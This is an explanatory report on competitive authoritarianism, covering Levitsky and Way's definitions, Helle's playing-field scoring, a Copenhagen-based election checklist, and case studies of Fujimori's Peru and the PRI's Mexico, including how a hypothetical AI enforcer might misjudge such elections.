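# Competitive authoritarianism: elections that follow the rules without a fair contest, and whether an AI enforcer would certify them

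## What competitive authoritarianism is and what a checklist can test

Competitive authoritarianism is a type of regime in which elections are the real route to power but incumbents abuse the state so much that the contest is unfair. Opposition parties are legal. They open offices, recruit candidates, campaign in public and occasionally win, but the governing party they face may draw on public money, dominate the news and rely on friendly judges. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way coined the term in 2002 for countries that fitted neither "democracy" nor "dictatorship".

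Under such a regime, polling stations can open on time, voters can mark their ballots in private, and officials can count correctly, even though the losing side never had a fair chance. Mexico's 1994 election is a good example. Levitsky and Way's 2010 book *Competitive Authoritarianism* describes it as technically clean, and repeats the scholar Jorge Castañeda's comparison of it to a soccer match with goalposts of unequal size, in which one team has eleven players plus the umpire while the other has six or seven players.

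Anyone who certifies elections from a sensible list of procedures may answer every question truthfully and still reach the wrong verdict when an election follows the rules without a fair contest. The error matters more if an AI system does the certifying and its rulings have consequences.

### The definition and its revision

Under the original four-part test, a democracy holds free, fair and competitive elections, lets all adults vote, and broadly protects civil liberties such as free speech, a free press and free association. It also has no unelected "tutelary" power, such as an army or a clergy, that limits what elected officials may do. *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?*, in the Journal of Democracy, quotes the 2002 definition of a competitive authoritarian regime as one where incumbents violate democratic rules "so often and to such an extent" that the regime falls below the usual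 minimum for democracy.

Under that wording, the offence is breaking rules. The 2010 book added a fifth attribute, a reasonably level playing field in the parties' access to money and state resources, the media, and impartial courts and agencies. Incumbents can violate it while breaking very few rules. Levitsky and Way admit that one could squeeze much of this into "free and fair elections" and "civil liberties", but they keep it separate for two reasons. First, unequal access to money and media does much of its damage between elections, so people who assess only the election often miss it. Second, access can become unequal without the government violating a civil liberty. A government that closes a newspaper plainly violates one, but a government whose business allies come to control the same newspaper does not, even though its critics may lose their platform just as surely.

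Under the revised definition, a regime falls short of democracy when incumbents' abuse of the state violates free elections, civil liberties or a level playing field. An uneven playing field can be enough by itself. Levitsky and Way give the example of Botswana, where voting and counting are reasonably clean but unequal finance, unequal media access and abuse of state institutions make the process unfair. *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* (Way and Levitsky, 2010) explains why a ruler might prefer this method. Parties without money or airtime weaken, collapse or go over to the government, and the ruler avoids the fraud and repression that would damage the country's standing abroad.

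### The boundaries with dictatorship and democracy

A regime is fully authoritarian when the opposition has no viable legal way to compete for executive power. Some of these regimes, such as China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia, have no national democratic institutions. Others formally have them, but everyone knows the election results in advance. Levitsky and Way treat an election as noncompetitive if the authorities regularly exclude major candidates, if repression or legal controls stop opposition parties from campaigning publicly, or if fraud is so massive that the official result bears almost no relation to what voters wanted.

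A government can cheat a good deal and stay below that line. Fraud in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004 came to about 10% of the vote, which was enough to change the result but small enough that voting still mattered. The competitive cases are those where the government fears losing, where incumbents "are forced to sweat", as *Competitive Authoritarianism* puts it.

Incumbents sometimes lose these elections, and a defeat is good evidence that the contest was real but poor evidence that it was fair. Scholars have been tempted to treat defeat as proof of democracy, which the political scientist Adam Przeworski described as a system in which parties lose elections. Levitsky and Way reject this as a dividing line because oppositions have often won on an uneven playing field, including in Nicaragua in 1990, Zambia in 1991, Belarus, Malawi and Ukraine in 1994, and Kenya in 2002. Hungary is a more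 recent example. NPR's *Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'* (2026) reported that the opposition there beat Viktor Orbán's party in a landslide in April 2026.

The boundary with democracy is harder to draw, because incumbents everywhere have some advantage. They hand out jobs, spend public money where it helps them and get more coverage. The United States is now a disputed case. Scholars who told NPR that it remains very much a democracy pointed to frequent public protest and to the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, who is still on the air even though President Trump has repeatedly called for his dismissal. That evidence concerns civil liberties and does not settle whether the electoral playing field is level.

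Not every mixed regime is competitive authoritarian. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, gave El Salvador, Latvia and Ukraine the same combined score for 1992–93, but Levitsky and Way point out that the three had little in common. El Salvador had an overbearing army and human-rights violations. Latvia denied citizenship rights to people of Russian descent. Ukraine had full citizenship and civilian control of its army, but it was competitive authoritarian. A combined score can therefore hide which democratic guarantee failed.

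### Resources, media and the law

Since all incumbents have advantages, Levitsky and Way set a deliberately high threshold. They call the playing field uneven only when three conditions hold together:

- incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends;
- the system consistently favours them over the opposition;
- the opposition's ability to organise and compete suffers serious harm.

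They then look for the imbalance in three places.

Their account starts with the abuse of resources, which is sometimes legal. In Guyana and Zimbabwe in the 1980s, special ministries or official subsidies financed only the governing party. Illicit methods are more common. Boris Yeltsin's 1996 campaign in Russia received tens of millions of dollars in diverted government bonds and spent between 30 and 150 times what the rules permitted the opposition. In Taiwan, the long-ruling Kuomintang owned a business empire worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. Governments can also cut off the opposition's donors. Ukrainian tax authorities routinely targeted businesses that financed the opposition, and in Ghana such businesses lost government contracts.

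The second imbalance is in the media. In many of these countries the state runs all television and most radio, while independent newspapers circulate freely but reach only a small urban readership. After Malawi replaced the dictator Hastings Banda with an elected president, Bakili Muluzi, one journalist complained that the news had merely changed from "Banda, Banda, Banda" to "Muluzi, Muluzi, Muluzi". Elsewhere there are many private outlets, but the government controls them indirectly. In Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma, the head of the presidential administration owned a popular television station and sent all the major stations instructions, known as *temnyki*, telling them how to cover events. Controlling news coverage through ownership, bribes, advertising or regulation, without formal censorship, is called media capture.

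The law is the third place to look, and for a checklist it is the most awkward, because the bodies that should catch violations are themselves part of the problem. Incumbents pack courts and electoral commissions, or bribe, blackmail and intimidate their members. *Competitive Authoritarianism* has several examples:

- In Belarus in 1996 the constitutional court stopped parliament's attempt to impeach President Lukashenka.
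- In Venezuela in 2003 the electoral authorities threw out signatures for a recall vote against President Hugo Chávez, who used the delay to rebuild support and then survived the vote.
- In Malaysia a packed judiciary settled a split in the ruling party in the prime minister's favour.

A reader of the official record would find in each case a competent body issuing a ruling.

Selective prosecution means applying valid laws to opponents while sparing allies who did the same things. Levitsky and Way, who discuss it under civil liberties, note that it "may involve the technically correct application of the law". Russia jailed the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky on tax charges after he began to finance opposition groups in 2003. In Croatia, independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997. An assessor could learn whether Khodorkovsky owed the tax by reading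 the judgment, but could not see the abuse without also knowing about the magnates Russia did not charge.

The figures in these examples come from journalists and country specialists, and some are imprecise, such as the range of 30 to 150. They are precise enough to show gaps far larger than any in an established democracy. They are less useful for judging a middling case, because the three conditions set no numerical threshold.

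### How common such regimes are

By this standard, Levitsky and Way counted 33 competitive authoritarian regimes in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) follows up on the 35 countries that had been in the category at some point between 1990 and 1995. Fifteen had become democracies, ten had stayed competitive authoritarian throughout, six had democratised and then returned to competitive authoritarianism, and four had become fully authoritarian. Other countries had since entered the category, bringing the 2019 total to 32.

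The count involves some discretion. Levitsky and Way left out Armenia, the Gambia, Malaysia and Ukraine, where power had recently changed hands, to give the new governments the benefit of the doubt.

Twenty-one of the 32 were in sub-Saharan Africa, and there the explanation is often weakness: rulers with thin bureaucracies, underfunded security forces and feeble parties cannot finish off their opponents even if they want to. The newer cases look different. Hungary, the Philippines, Turkey and Venezuela had reasonably independent courts, a more or less established rule of law, well-regarded private media and strong opposition parties. A leader who wanted to tilt the field in such a country had to win large majorities first, and then use them to change the constitution and the electoral rules. Levitsky and Way say that the methods had to be subtler too, because domestic and foreign scrutiny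 was closer. (They judged that Venezuela had since crossed into full authoritarianism.)

This trend makes procedural tests less reliable. The stronger a country's institutions were at the start, the more likely it is that the incumbent's unfair advantage comes from a law that parliament voted for and the government officially published.

### Helle's criticism of the playing field

All of this assumes that scholars can recognize an uneven playing field. The political scientist Svein-Erik Helle doubts that Levitsky and Way's version of the concept is good enough for that.

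Part of the complaint is that the categories overlap. Levitsky and Way describe access to the law in terms of biased referees, but they score it by whether incumbents politicise state institutions in general. Raiding the treasury or taking over state television politicises state institutions, so a country that fails on resources or media should automatically fail on law too. Yet in their own scores, Benin, Botswana and Madagascar fail elsewhere but pass on law.

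Helle also objects that the definition includes causes and effects. The field counts as uneven only if incumbents' abuse produced the disparity and the disparity seriously hurt the opposition. Intent is often impossible to show. The state-owned Debswana company's monopoly in Botswana's diamond industry surely helps the governing party, but it is hard to prove that anyone established it for that purpose. Harm is also hard to establish. In Zambia in 2011, the ruling Movement for Multiparty Democracy (MMD) had far more money than its opponents but lost after they encouraged voters to take its bribes and vote against it.

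The scoring allows only "even" or "uneven". Zimbabwe gets the same score throughout, although Levitsky and Way describe its playing field as becoming much more even after the late 1990s. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce such judgements. When Helle asked for coding guides or a list of sources beyond the book, Levitsky and Way replied that the book contained what they had used.

Helle's replacement defines the playing field simply as the balance between incumbent and opposition in access to resources, media and the law, and breaks it into parts:

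| Attribute | Components |
| --- | --- |
| Resources | Internal party funds, private donations, legal public funding, illicit public funding, foreign funding |
| Media | Private media, public media, and popular, social and communal media |
| Law | Electoral management bodies, courts |

For each component, a coder answers questions on a scale from −4 (access totally favours the opposition) through 0 (roughly even) to +4 (access totally favours the incumbent). The answers cover a whole electoral cycle, which runs from the settlement of the last complaint about one election to the settlement of the last complaint about the next. The coder averages the answers within each component and multiplies the average by a weight of 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on how much the component matters in that country. For example, if two questions about private media score +3 and +1, the average is +2. In a country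 where private media matter a great deal, the weight is 1.5 and the weighted score is +3. Where almost nobody uses private media, the weight is 0 and the component drops out. The coder then combines and standardises the weighted scores.

Applying the method to Zambia between 1991 and 2011 shows details that a yes-or-no score would miss. Access to media and to the law became more even, while access to resources favoured the MMD throughout. The playing field was somewhat more level in 2006, when the MMD won, than in 2011, when it lost.

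The criticism of the scoring seems right, and the Zambian result is a useful warning against judging fairness by the outcome. But the new method has weaknesses too. Helle coded Zambia from published literature, which Helle concedes is harder to do well than collecting fresh data, and the importance weights are as much a matter of opinion as anything in the original. Without intent as a criterion, a party that is poor because few people support it can look much like one whose donors the tax office has frightened away. Helle also acknowledges that Levitsky and Way used a crude scale because they were sorting countries into types and needed a cut-off. Anyone who has to rule on whether an election met a standard needs one too.

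### Ten formal items and three fairness items

The most influential attempt to write down such a standard is the *Document of the Copenhagen Meeting of the Conference on the Human Dimension*, which 35 states agreed on in June 1990, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Hungary and Turkey. They met as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). OSCE observers still assess elections against the document's commitments.

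The formal checklist below was compiled for this reference, and no international body uses it in this form. It draws on the Copenhagen commitments and on the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. A person could check each item using laws and official records. Mexico, Peru and Venezuela were not parties to the Copenhagen commitments, so the list is a standard for assessing their elections but does not bind them.

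| Formal item | Basis in the CSCE document | Record that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Elections on schedule | 7.1 | Constitution, official election dates |
| 2. Adult suffrage | 7.3 | Electoral law, voter register |
| 3. Secret ballot | 5.1, 7.4 | Electoral law, polling procedures |
| 4. More than one party on the ballot | 7.2, 7.6 | The ballot paper |
| 5. Candidates admitted under published criteria | 5.8, 7.5 | Statute, registration decisions |
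| 6. A lawfully constituted election commission | 5.3 in general terms; mainly the Venice Code | Appointment records |
| 7. Observers admitted | 8 | Accreditation lists |
| 8. Results published by polling station | 7.4, in part | The commission's published results |
| 9. Appeal to a court | 5.10 in general terms; mainly the Venice Code | Electoral law, court files |
| 10. The winner takes office | 7.9 | Official gazette |

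Item 8 is stricter than its source. The Copenhagen states promised honest counting and public results, but not a breakdown by polling station. The breakdown matters because parties and observers can compare it with the tallies they saw at each station.

Most of the other changes run in the opposite direction, because making an item checkable means dropping the words that call for an opinion. The CSCE states agreed to let citizens seek office "without discrimination", but item 5 keeps only the published criteria. The Venice Code calls for an impartial election commission, but item 6 requires only that the members took their seats lawfully. The suffrage item also leaves a gap, because paragraph 7.3 covers only adult citizens. A literal reader could therefore pass Latvia in the early 1990s, when the state's main democratic failing was refusing citizenship rights to people of Russian descent.

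The states at Copenhagen did not think that procedure was enough. In paragraph 2 they agreed that the rule of law "does not mean merely a formal legality". They also made three commitments that correspond closely to Levitsky and Way's three disparities, and these supply the fairness items:

- **Separation of state and party** (5.4). The state and political parties must be clearly separate, which bears on the use of public money, staff and offices in a campaign.
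- **Equal treatment of contestants** (7.6). Parties must be able to compete on the basis of equal treatment by the law and by the authorities. Selective prosecution belongs here.
- **Non-discriminatory access to the media** (7.8). No legal or administrative obstacle may stand in the way of access for anyone who wishes to take part in the election.

No single record settles any of these. If a minister opens a hospital two weeks before the vote, somebody has to decide whether that is governing or campaigning. Checking for equal treatment requires a comparison with people who did the same thing but were not prosecuted, and they do not appear in the file. Media access may depend on who controls a holding company, which the owners may have tried to hide. Even when the facts are known, somebody has to judge how much advantage is too much, because incumbents normally have some.

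Reading the fairness items literally would defeat their purpose. If friends of the government buy the country's main television stations and those stations ignore the opposition, the government has still kept its promise as paragraph 7.8 words it, because no law or official stands in anyone's way. A governing party can also satisfy the ban in 5.4 on merging parties with the state on paper, by keeping its own bank account and letterhead while civil servants run its campaign. Calling these fairness items therefore assumes a reader who considers purpose and circumstances. A formalist, who decides by the letter of the rule and precedent, could turn them into items 11, 12 and 13.

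### What an AI enforcer would do with the list

In this report, an AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system with authority to rule on whether a government has kept to constitutional guarantees, and to trigger consequences if it has not. The system would collect the electoral law, appointment records, candidate decisions, results files and court rulings. It would then answer each checklist item with reasons and combine the answers into a ruling. A government that failed the check might lose outside funding or recognition, or some power that the constitution makes conditional on a proper election.

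Levitsky and Way's biased referees are people whom a government can appoint, bribe or frighten. An AI enforcer beyond the government's reach would be harder to capture in those ways, and it could apply the same standard to every country and publish its reasons. But most of the records in the table come from the state under examination. If the enforcer accepts a packed court's rulings as settling item 9, its finding on that item will reflect the court's bias.

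The enforcer could make a false certification, ruling that an unfair election complied with the guarantees, or a false condemnation, ruling that a fair election violated them. With the ten formal items alone, the obvious danger is false certification. Botswana, as Levitsky and Way describe it, had reasonably clean voting and counting, and its unfairness lay in finance, media and the use of state institutions, none of which the ten items cover. Rules that are each acceptable can also do harm in combination, an objection the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele has made to governance checklists in general.

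Adding the fairness items lets the checklist detect these abuses, but also makes it more likely to condemn a democracy wrongly. Levitsky and Way note that US congressional district races take place on an uneven field, but they do not count this against American democracy because incumbents of both major parties enjoy the advantage. An enforcer that measured only the gap between incumbent and challenger could condemn all of these races. The Kuomintang's 50-to-1 spending is easy to judge unfair. The enforcer would need a threshold somewhere between these cases, and whoever set it would be deciding how much unfairness a democracy may contain.

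## Peru under Fujimori: buying television in a private market

Peru under President Alberto Fujimori was a clear case of competitive authoritarianism. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed the owners of almost every television channel, at a cost of more than $3 million a month. Yet the main channels stayed in private hands, and Peru had no censorship law. The constitution provided for opposition parties, regular elections, a limit on presidential terms and a free press.

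Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and an insurgency by the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path. Two years later he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. He won again in 1995, under a new constitution, and in 2000. Some of his popularity was genuine, because inflation had fallen from over 7,000% to 10% in five years and the guerrillas had lost their leader.

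The bribes are public knowledge because Montesinos documented them. He demanded receipts and filmed himself handing over cash, which gave him proof of the recipients' guilt. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) compare what he paid to judges, politicians and the media. They used some of the receipts, transcripts of 66 of his meetings, congressional reports, insiders' testimony and their own interviews, including with the two chief prosecutors. Their data cover 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

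### Deals with the owners

Peru had one state channel, five private broadcasters and two cable news outlets. Montesinos already controlled the state channel, and bought all five private broadcasters and one cable outlet. Channel 4, the most watched, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 9 took $50,000 to fire two journalists, and the owner of Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in return for business help and favours in court.

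The agreement with Channel 2 looked like an ordinary commercial contract. It referred to Montesinos only as "the Contractor" and required him to pay $500,000 at the start of each month, with a penalty of 1% a day if he was late. In return, he could review each day's news before it aired. The channel needed his written approval to show anything about presidential or congressional candidates, or about politics at all.

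No court would have enforced these deals, because Peruvian law voids contracts that go against the public interest. Montesinos therefore needed terms that both sides had reason to keep. He paid in monthly instalments, so an owner who broke the agreement would lose the remaining payments. The channel also gave him a letter of credit for each month's payment, which he destroyed once the channel had done what it agreed to do. Each side could also ruin the other by revealing the deal.

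The government did not rely on cash alone. State advertising rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999, making the government Peru's biggest advertiser. Media companies that owed taxes could work off the debt by running free government health advertisements. When Channels 2 and 4 owed a bank about $13 million, Montesinos persuaded the bank's managing director to refinance the loans and, in exchange, fixed a tax problem for him.

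Governments that capture media through private owners generally exploit weaknesses of this kind, such as debts, tax arrears, lawsuits or dependence on public advertising. They can relieve any of these pressures or make them worse. The owner keeps the licence and viewers still see several competing channels, but a single office decides what all of them report. Hungary's pro-government media later showed that bribery is not essential.

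One owner, Baruch Ivcher, who held a majority of Channel 2, turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997 his channel then reported that agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The interior ministry stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, and the law barred non-citizens from owning a television channel. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. The affair led to demonstrations in Lima, a protest from the Catholic bishops and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives.

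Ivcher's case left official papers recording a decision on citizenship, a rule about ownership and a court order, and their timing could have raised suspicion. But the deals with cooperative owners left no public record, and Montesinos held the only copy of the Channel 2 contract. An AI enforcer reading Peru's statutes and ownership records would have found private companies under private control and no law against criticism.

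### What the prices show

| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the larger ones | More than $3 million |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | About $250,000 |

The figures come from McMillan and Zoido, who call the total for judges a guess because they lacked payment data for 26 judges. They treat the prices as evidence of revealed preference, the economic idea that people show how much they value something by what they will pay for it. On that reasoning, Montesinos feared television more than any other check on his power.

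McMillan and Zoido explain the higher price of television owners mainly by their bargaining position. They accept that the owners' greater wealth helped them hold out for more than judges did, but point out that the channels were deep in debt. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five others to stay where they were and inform for him. He could choose among 69, so no single politician could charge much. He also needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But he had to buy every widely watched television channel, because any one hostile broadcaster could expose him.

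McMillan and Zoido also argue that more was at stake with television than with the courts or Congress. Television can still alert the public to an abuse after judges and opposition politicians have failed to stop it, but they can do little if the public never hears of it. They write V(M, J) for the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J does the same for the judiciary. They claim that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0, so controlling the judges was valuable to him only if he also controlled the media.

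Bargaining power and fear both push up a price, and the records don't show how much each contributed. The hundredfold gap between the price of a channel owner and that of a politician therefore does not mean that television constrained the regime a hundred times as much. The ranking of channel owners above politicians is more secure, because it fits how Montesinos behaved. He said he met the channel owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. At a meeting in 1999, a general told him, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

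### The channel he left alone

The only channel that received no bribe was Channel N, a cable outlet with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled for a century, and the owners may have valued their reputation too highly to accept one. Montesinos may also have thought the channel harmless. He openly scorned *El Comercio*, which had a print run of 80,000, and said he worried instead about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

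On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman showed journalists a video of Montesinos, the secret-police chief, paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos ordered the channels to play it down, but Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels then began showing it too, perhaps because so many people already knew about it. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan from Montesinos. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

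Peruvians had long suspected corruption, and newspapers had reported it. McMillan and Zoido argue that the broadcasts made it common knowledge, because viewers learned both what had happened and that everyone else knew. This matters because protesting alone is dangerous and useless, so people hold back until they expect others to join them.

Exposing abuses does not always bring down a government. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate a vote. Thousands demonstrated, but Kuchma stayed in office. Fujimori was in a weaker position, because economic growth had slowed to 1.2% a year and that spring's election had set off protests. Channel N helped bring down a government that was already in trouble, and nobody can say whether it would have brought down a stable one.

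### How far television moves votes

Montesinos told associates that they had won because they paid the channels. That is evidence of what he believed, but he may have been wrong about voters, as he was about Channel N.

Russia's 1999 parliamentary election offers a better test. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared results in areas with different access to NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. Places with good reception might have voted differently anyway, for example because they were richer, so the study adjusts for measured differences between areas and treats the remaining variation in the signal as accidental.

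By this estimate, NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the major opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so some of the effect may have come from people who stayed at home instead of changing sides. These effects are nearly as large as the fraud in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, and a government that silenced a channel like NTV might gain as much without tampering with the ballots.

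The estimate depends on the reach of NTV's signal being accidental after the adjustments. If the areas without NTV differed politically in some unmeasured way, part of the 8.9 points comes from that difference. The figure also doesn't measure the effect of balanced news, because a channel can be independent of the government without being neutral. NTV was the only independent national channel, and a second one would probably have changed fewer minds.

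Later evidence is surprisingly limited, and it is mixed. Autocratic governments usually suppress independent media at home, so researchers have turned to studying foreign broadcasts. Social media may also change how persuasive independent news is. The Russian result is good evidence that control of television can decide a close election, but its estimates can't be applied to Peru, where the only independent channel reached a tiny audience.

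### Scoring the 2000 election

The Organization of American States (OAS) sent more than 100 observers at the Peruvian government's invitation. Most of the evidence for the scores comes from their final report, *Electoral Observation Mission in Peru* (2000), which found that the process fell "far short of what could be called free and fair". The OAS later described Peru's 2001 elections, held under a transitional government, as clean and fair.

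| Item | Score | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Elections on schedule | Pass | First round on 9 April, runoff on 28 May |
| 2. Adult suffrage | Pass | An electorate of more than 14 million |
| 3. Secret ballot | Pass | Guaranteed in law, though many voters were misinformed about it |
| 4. More than one party on the ballot | Pass, disputed | The challenger boycotted the runoff |
| 5. Candidates admitted under published criteria | Fail | Fujimori's third candidacy |
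| 6. A lawfully constituted election commission | Pass | Members appointed under amended laws |
| 7. Observers admitted | Pass | OAS and Peruvian observers at the polls |
| 8. Results published by polling station | Fail | The election office broke its promise to supply them |
| 9. Appeal to a court | Doubtful | The top electoral body's rulings were final |
| 10. The winner takes office | Pass | Fujimori stayed in power until the collapse |
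| Separation of state and party | Fail | Public staff, food aid and soldiers used in the campaign |
| Equal treatment of contestants | Fail | Harassment of opponents and critical media |
| Non-discriminatory access to the media | Fail | No regular or impartial access for the opposition |

Item 5 is the clearest formal failure. The 1993 constitution allowed a president one consecutive re-election, and Fujimori had already won in 1990 and 1995. In 1996 Congress passed an "authentic interpretation" law that opened the way to a third term. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the law did not apply to Fujimori. Three of its members soon lost their posts, which left the Tribunal with too few to function, and the National Elections Panel, the country's highest electoral authority, let him stand. An enforcer that took the Panel's decision as final would have marked this item as a pass, but it is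 scored as a fail here because the competent court had already ruled against him.

The count is a weaker case. The election office had promised hourly figures for each polling station, but the OAS never received them. The totals showed almost 1.4 million more votes than voters, which the office blamed on officials at 12,084 polling stations who did not enter the number of voters. That may well be true. Each party was entitled to an original copy of every station's return, but outsiders could not easily check the explanation without a published breakdown.

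Peru passes item 9 if the Panel itself counts as a court. The law put the Panel in charge of electoral justice and barred court challenges to its decisions. Peru passes item 6 only on the public record, since the receipts that McMillan and Zoido collected show payments to two of the Panel's judges.

The runoff shows that some of the passes mean little. The observers wanted at least ten more days to test the vote-counting software and train polling staff. The Panel refused, citing the constitutional deadline for a second round, and kept the election on schedule. The challenger, Alejandro Toledo, called for a boycott but formally remained a candidate. Human Rights Watch's *Elections in Peru* (2000) called the result an election "with a single candidate".

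Peru fails all three fairness items, though the evidence varies in quality. The OAS observers confirmed for themselves that public resources and officials were helping Fujimori's campaign. Complaints of selective tax inspections were harder to judge because the tax authority said inspections were part of its legal duties, and most people who complained to the mission about the election supplied no proof. Ivcher's case is firmer evidence of unequal treatment, even though it happened three years before the vote.

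The observers could identify unequal media access without the secret contracts, by monitoring what newspapers and television carried. They were reporting it in March 2000, six months before the Kouri video aired.

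## Mexico under the PRI: state money and the reforms of the 1990s

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which began under another name, governed for 71 years, from 1929 to 2000, compared with ten for Fujimori in Peru. It held regular elections throughout, and presidents changed every six years, so none needed a doubtful third term like Fujimori's. The party's great advantage was public money. Competition later became much fairer while the PRI was still in office, partly through rules that anyone could check against a set of accounts.

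### How the party stayed in power

The PRI was strongest in the countryside, where President Lázaro Cárdenas had redistributed land in the 1930s. *Electoral Reform in Mexico's Hegemonic Party System* (Klesner 1997) explains that gratitude for the land was only part of the reason. Farmers on communal land often owed money to local bosses, who delivered their votes to the party. Rural PRI candidates seldom faced a challenger, and usually took more than 90% of the vote when they did. In the cities the party relied on allied unions, neighbourhood associations and public employees who owed their jobs to political contacts.

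Electoral law also favored the PRI. From 1946 a party needed 30,000 members across at least two-thirds of the states to register, which ruled out regional parties. The government controlled the election commission, and Congress, where the PRI held over 90% of the seats, confirmed the results.

The PRI wanted some opposition, because winning unopposed looked bad. After nobody else stood for president in 1976, the government made it easier to register a party and offered the opposition more seats in Congress. Casar (1995) points out in *The 1994 Mexican Presidential Elections* that the government kept complete control of the count.

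That control mattered most in 1988, when Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the former president's son, broke with the PRI and ran against it. The official result gave the PRI's Carlos Salinas 50.7% of the valid vote. In *1994 Elections in Mexico*, Reding calls Cárdenas the likely true winner. But in most elections, the PRI did not need fraud to produce its winning margin.

### Why the opposition stayed small

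The political scientist Kenneth Greene offers an explanation in *Why Dominant Parties Lose* for why unhappy voters kept supporting the PRI, and sets out the underlying model in *Creating Competition* (Greene, 2007). In the 1980s the PRI presided over Mexico's worst economic crisis since the Great Depression. Yet 43% of the voters who thought worst of its economic record still planned to vote for it in 1994.

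Greene's answer begins with a ruling party's advantage in money and other resources. It can divert funds from state-owned companies, hide party money in the public budget, hand out government jobs, take kickbacks from businesses that need protection, and use public offices, vehicles and staff in its campaigns. Private donors don't give to the opposition because they fear retaliation. The party can then outspend everyone else and win elections "before election day", without much fraud or violence.

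The next step is about who joins the opposition. Greene divides politically active people into office-seekers, who mainly want to be elected, and message-seekers, who mainly want to spread their views. An office-seeker compares what each party offers:

*expected benefit = p × s × (O + E) − c*

*p* is the party's chance of winning, *s* is the person's chance of getting its nomination, *O* is the value of holding office, *E* is the value of speaking for a party one agrees with, and *c* is the personal cost of joining. *E* falls with the square of the distance between the person's policy views and the party's. For a message-seeker, the net benefit of joining is *E × (p + β) − c*, where β is a constant. Because of β, joining can be worthwhile even if the party is certain to lose.

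Since *p* multiplies everything an office-seeker stands to gain, ambitious moderates would make sacrifices for no gain by joining a party with no hope of winning. They join the ruling party instead. The opposition is left with people who strongly dislike the government's policies, and the more unequal the resources, the stronger that dislike has to be. These recruits set the party's positions, moving it away from the average voter. The party then loses, and the next generation of moderates also sees no hope of winning with it.

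Repression also raises *c* and has the same effect, but a government can overdo it. In the harshest version of the model, no office-seeker joins the opposition until its chance of winning reaches about 48%. Under repression this severe, opponents may give up on parties and turn to protest or revolution, which leaves the ruling party without the competitors it needs for a respectable election.

The PRI faced the National Action Party (PAN) on its right and the Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), which Cárdenas founded after 1988, on its left. Both opposition parties wanted democracy, but they disagreed too much about the economy to unite against the PRI.

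To test the theory, Greene's team collected 1,470 survey responses from leaders and activists of the three parties in 1999. He matched the year each opposition member joined to the size of the state-owned sector at the time, his proxy for the PRI's access to public money. State companies accounted for about 17% of the economy in the 1970s, 22.3% in 1983 and 5.5% in 2000. In both opposition parties, office-seekers who joined when the state sector was large held more extreme economic views than those who joined after it had shrunk. The share of office-seekers among the PAN's recruits also rose, from about half in the 1970s to nearly 60% in the 1990s. Neither economic growth nor national income explained how extreme the recruits were.

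This supports the theory, though less firmly than a series of surveys over thirty years would have. Greene had to infer the views of the 1970s from people still active in 1999. The statistical models account for only 10 to 12% of the variation in members' opinions. The size of the state sector is also an indirect measure, since it shows how much money the PRI could have diverted, not how much it took.

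### A clean count in 1994

By 1994 the PRI had less to hand out, and it badly needed a credible election. In January the Zapatista rebels rose up in the southern state of Chiapas, and within weeks the main parties agreed on new election rules. Citizens without party ties now held six of the eleven votes on the Federal Electoral Institute's council, though the interior minister still chaired it. A lottery selected the polling officials, and foreign observers came for the first time. In March an assassin killed the PRI's candidate, and Ernesto Zedillo replaced him.

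Zedillo won with 48.7% of all votes cast, against 25.9% for the PAN and 16.6% for Cárdenas, on a turnout of almost 78%. Civic Alliance, a Mexican observer coalition, saw officials at more than two-thirds of the polling stations it covered turn away voters who had valid cards but whose names were not on the list. The PRD alleged that the lists left out 8 million voters. Casar calculates that even if that was true and all of them would have chosen Cárdenas, Zedillo would still have won by more than 3 million votes.

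In *Radiografía del gasto electoral*, De Swaan (2000) reports that the PRI spent 312 million of the 399 million pesos that all parties spent on the campaign, nearly four-fifths. Greene puts its share at 72%. The law limited spending, but Mirón Lince notes in *Competencia electoral* that the limits were so high that all nine parties together spent less than the limit for a single party.

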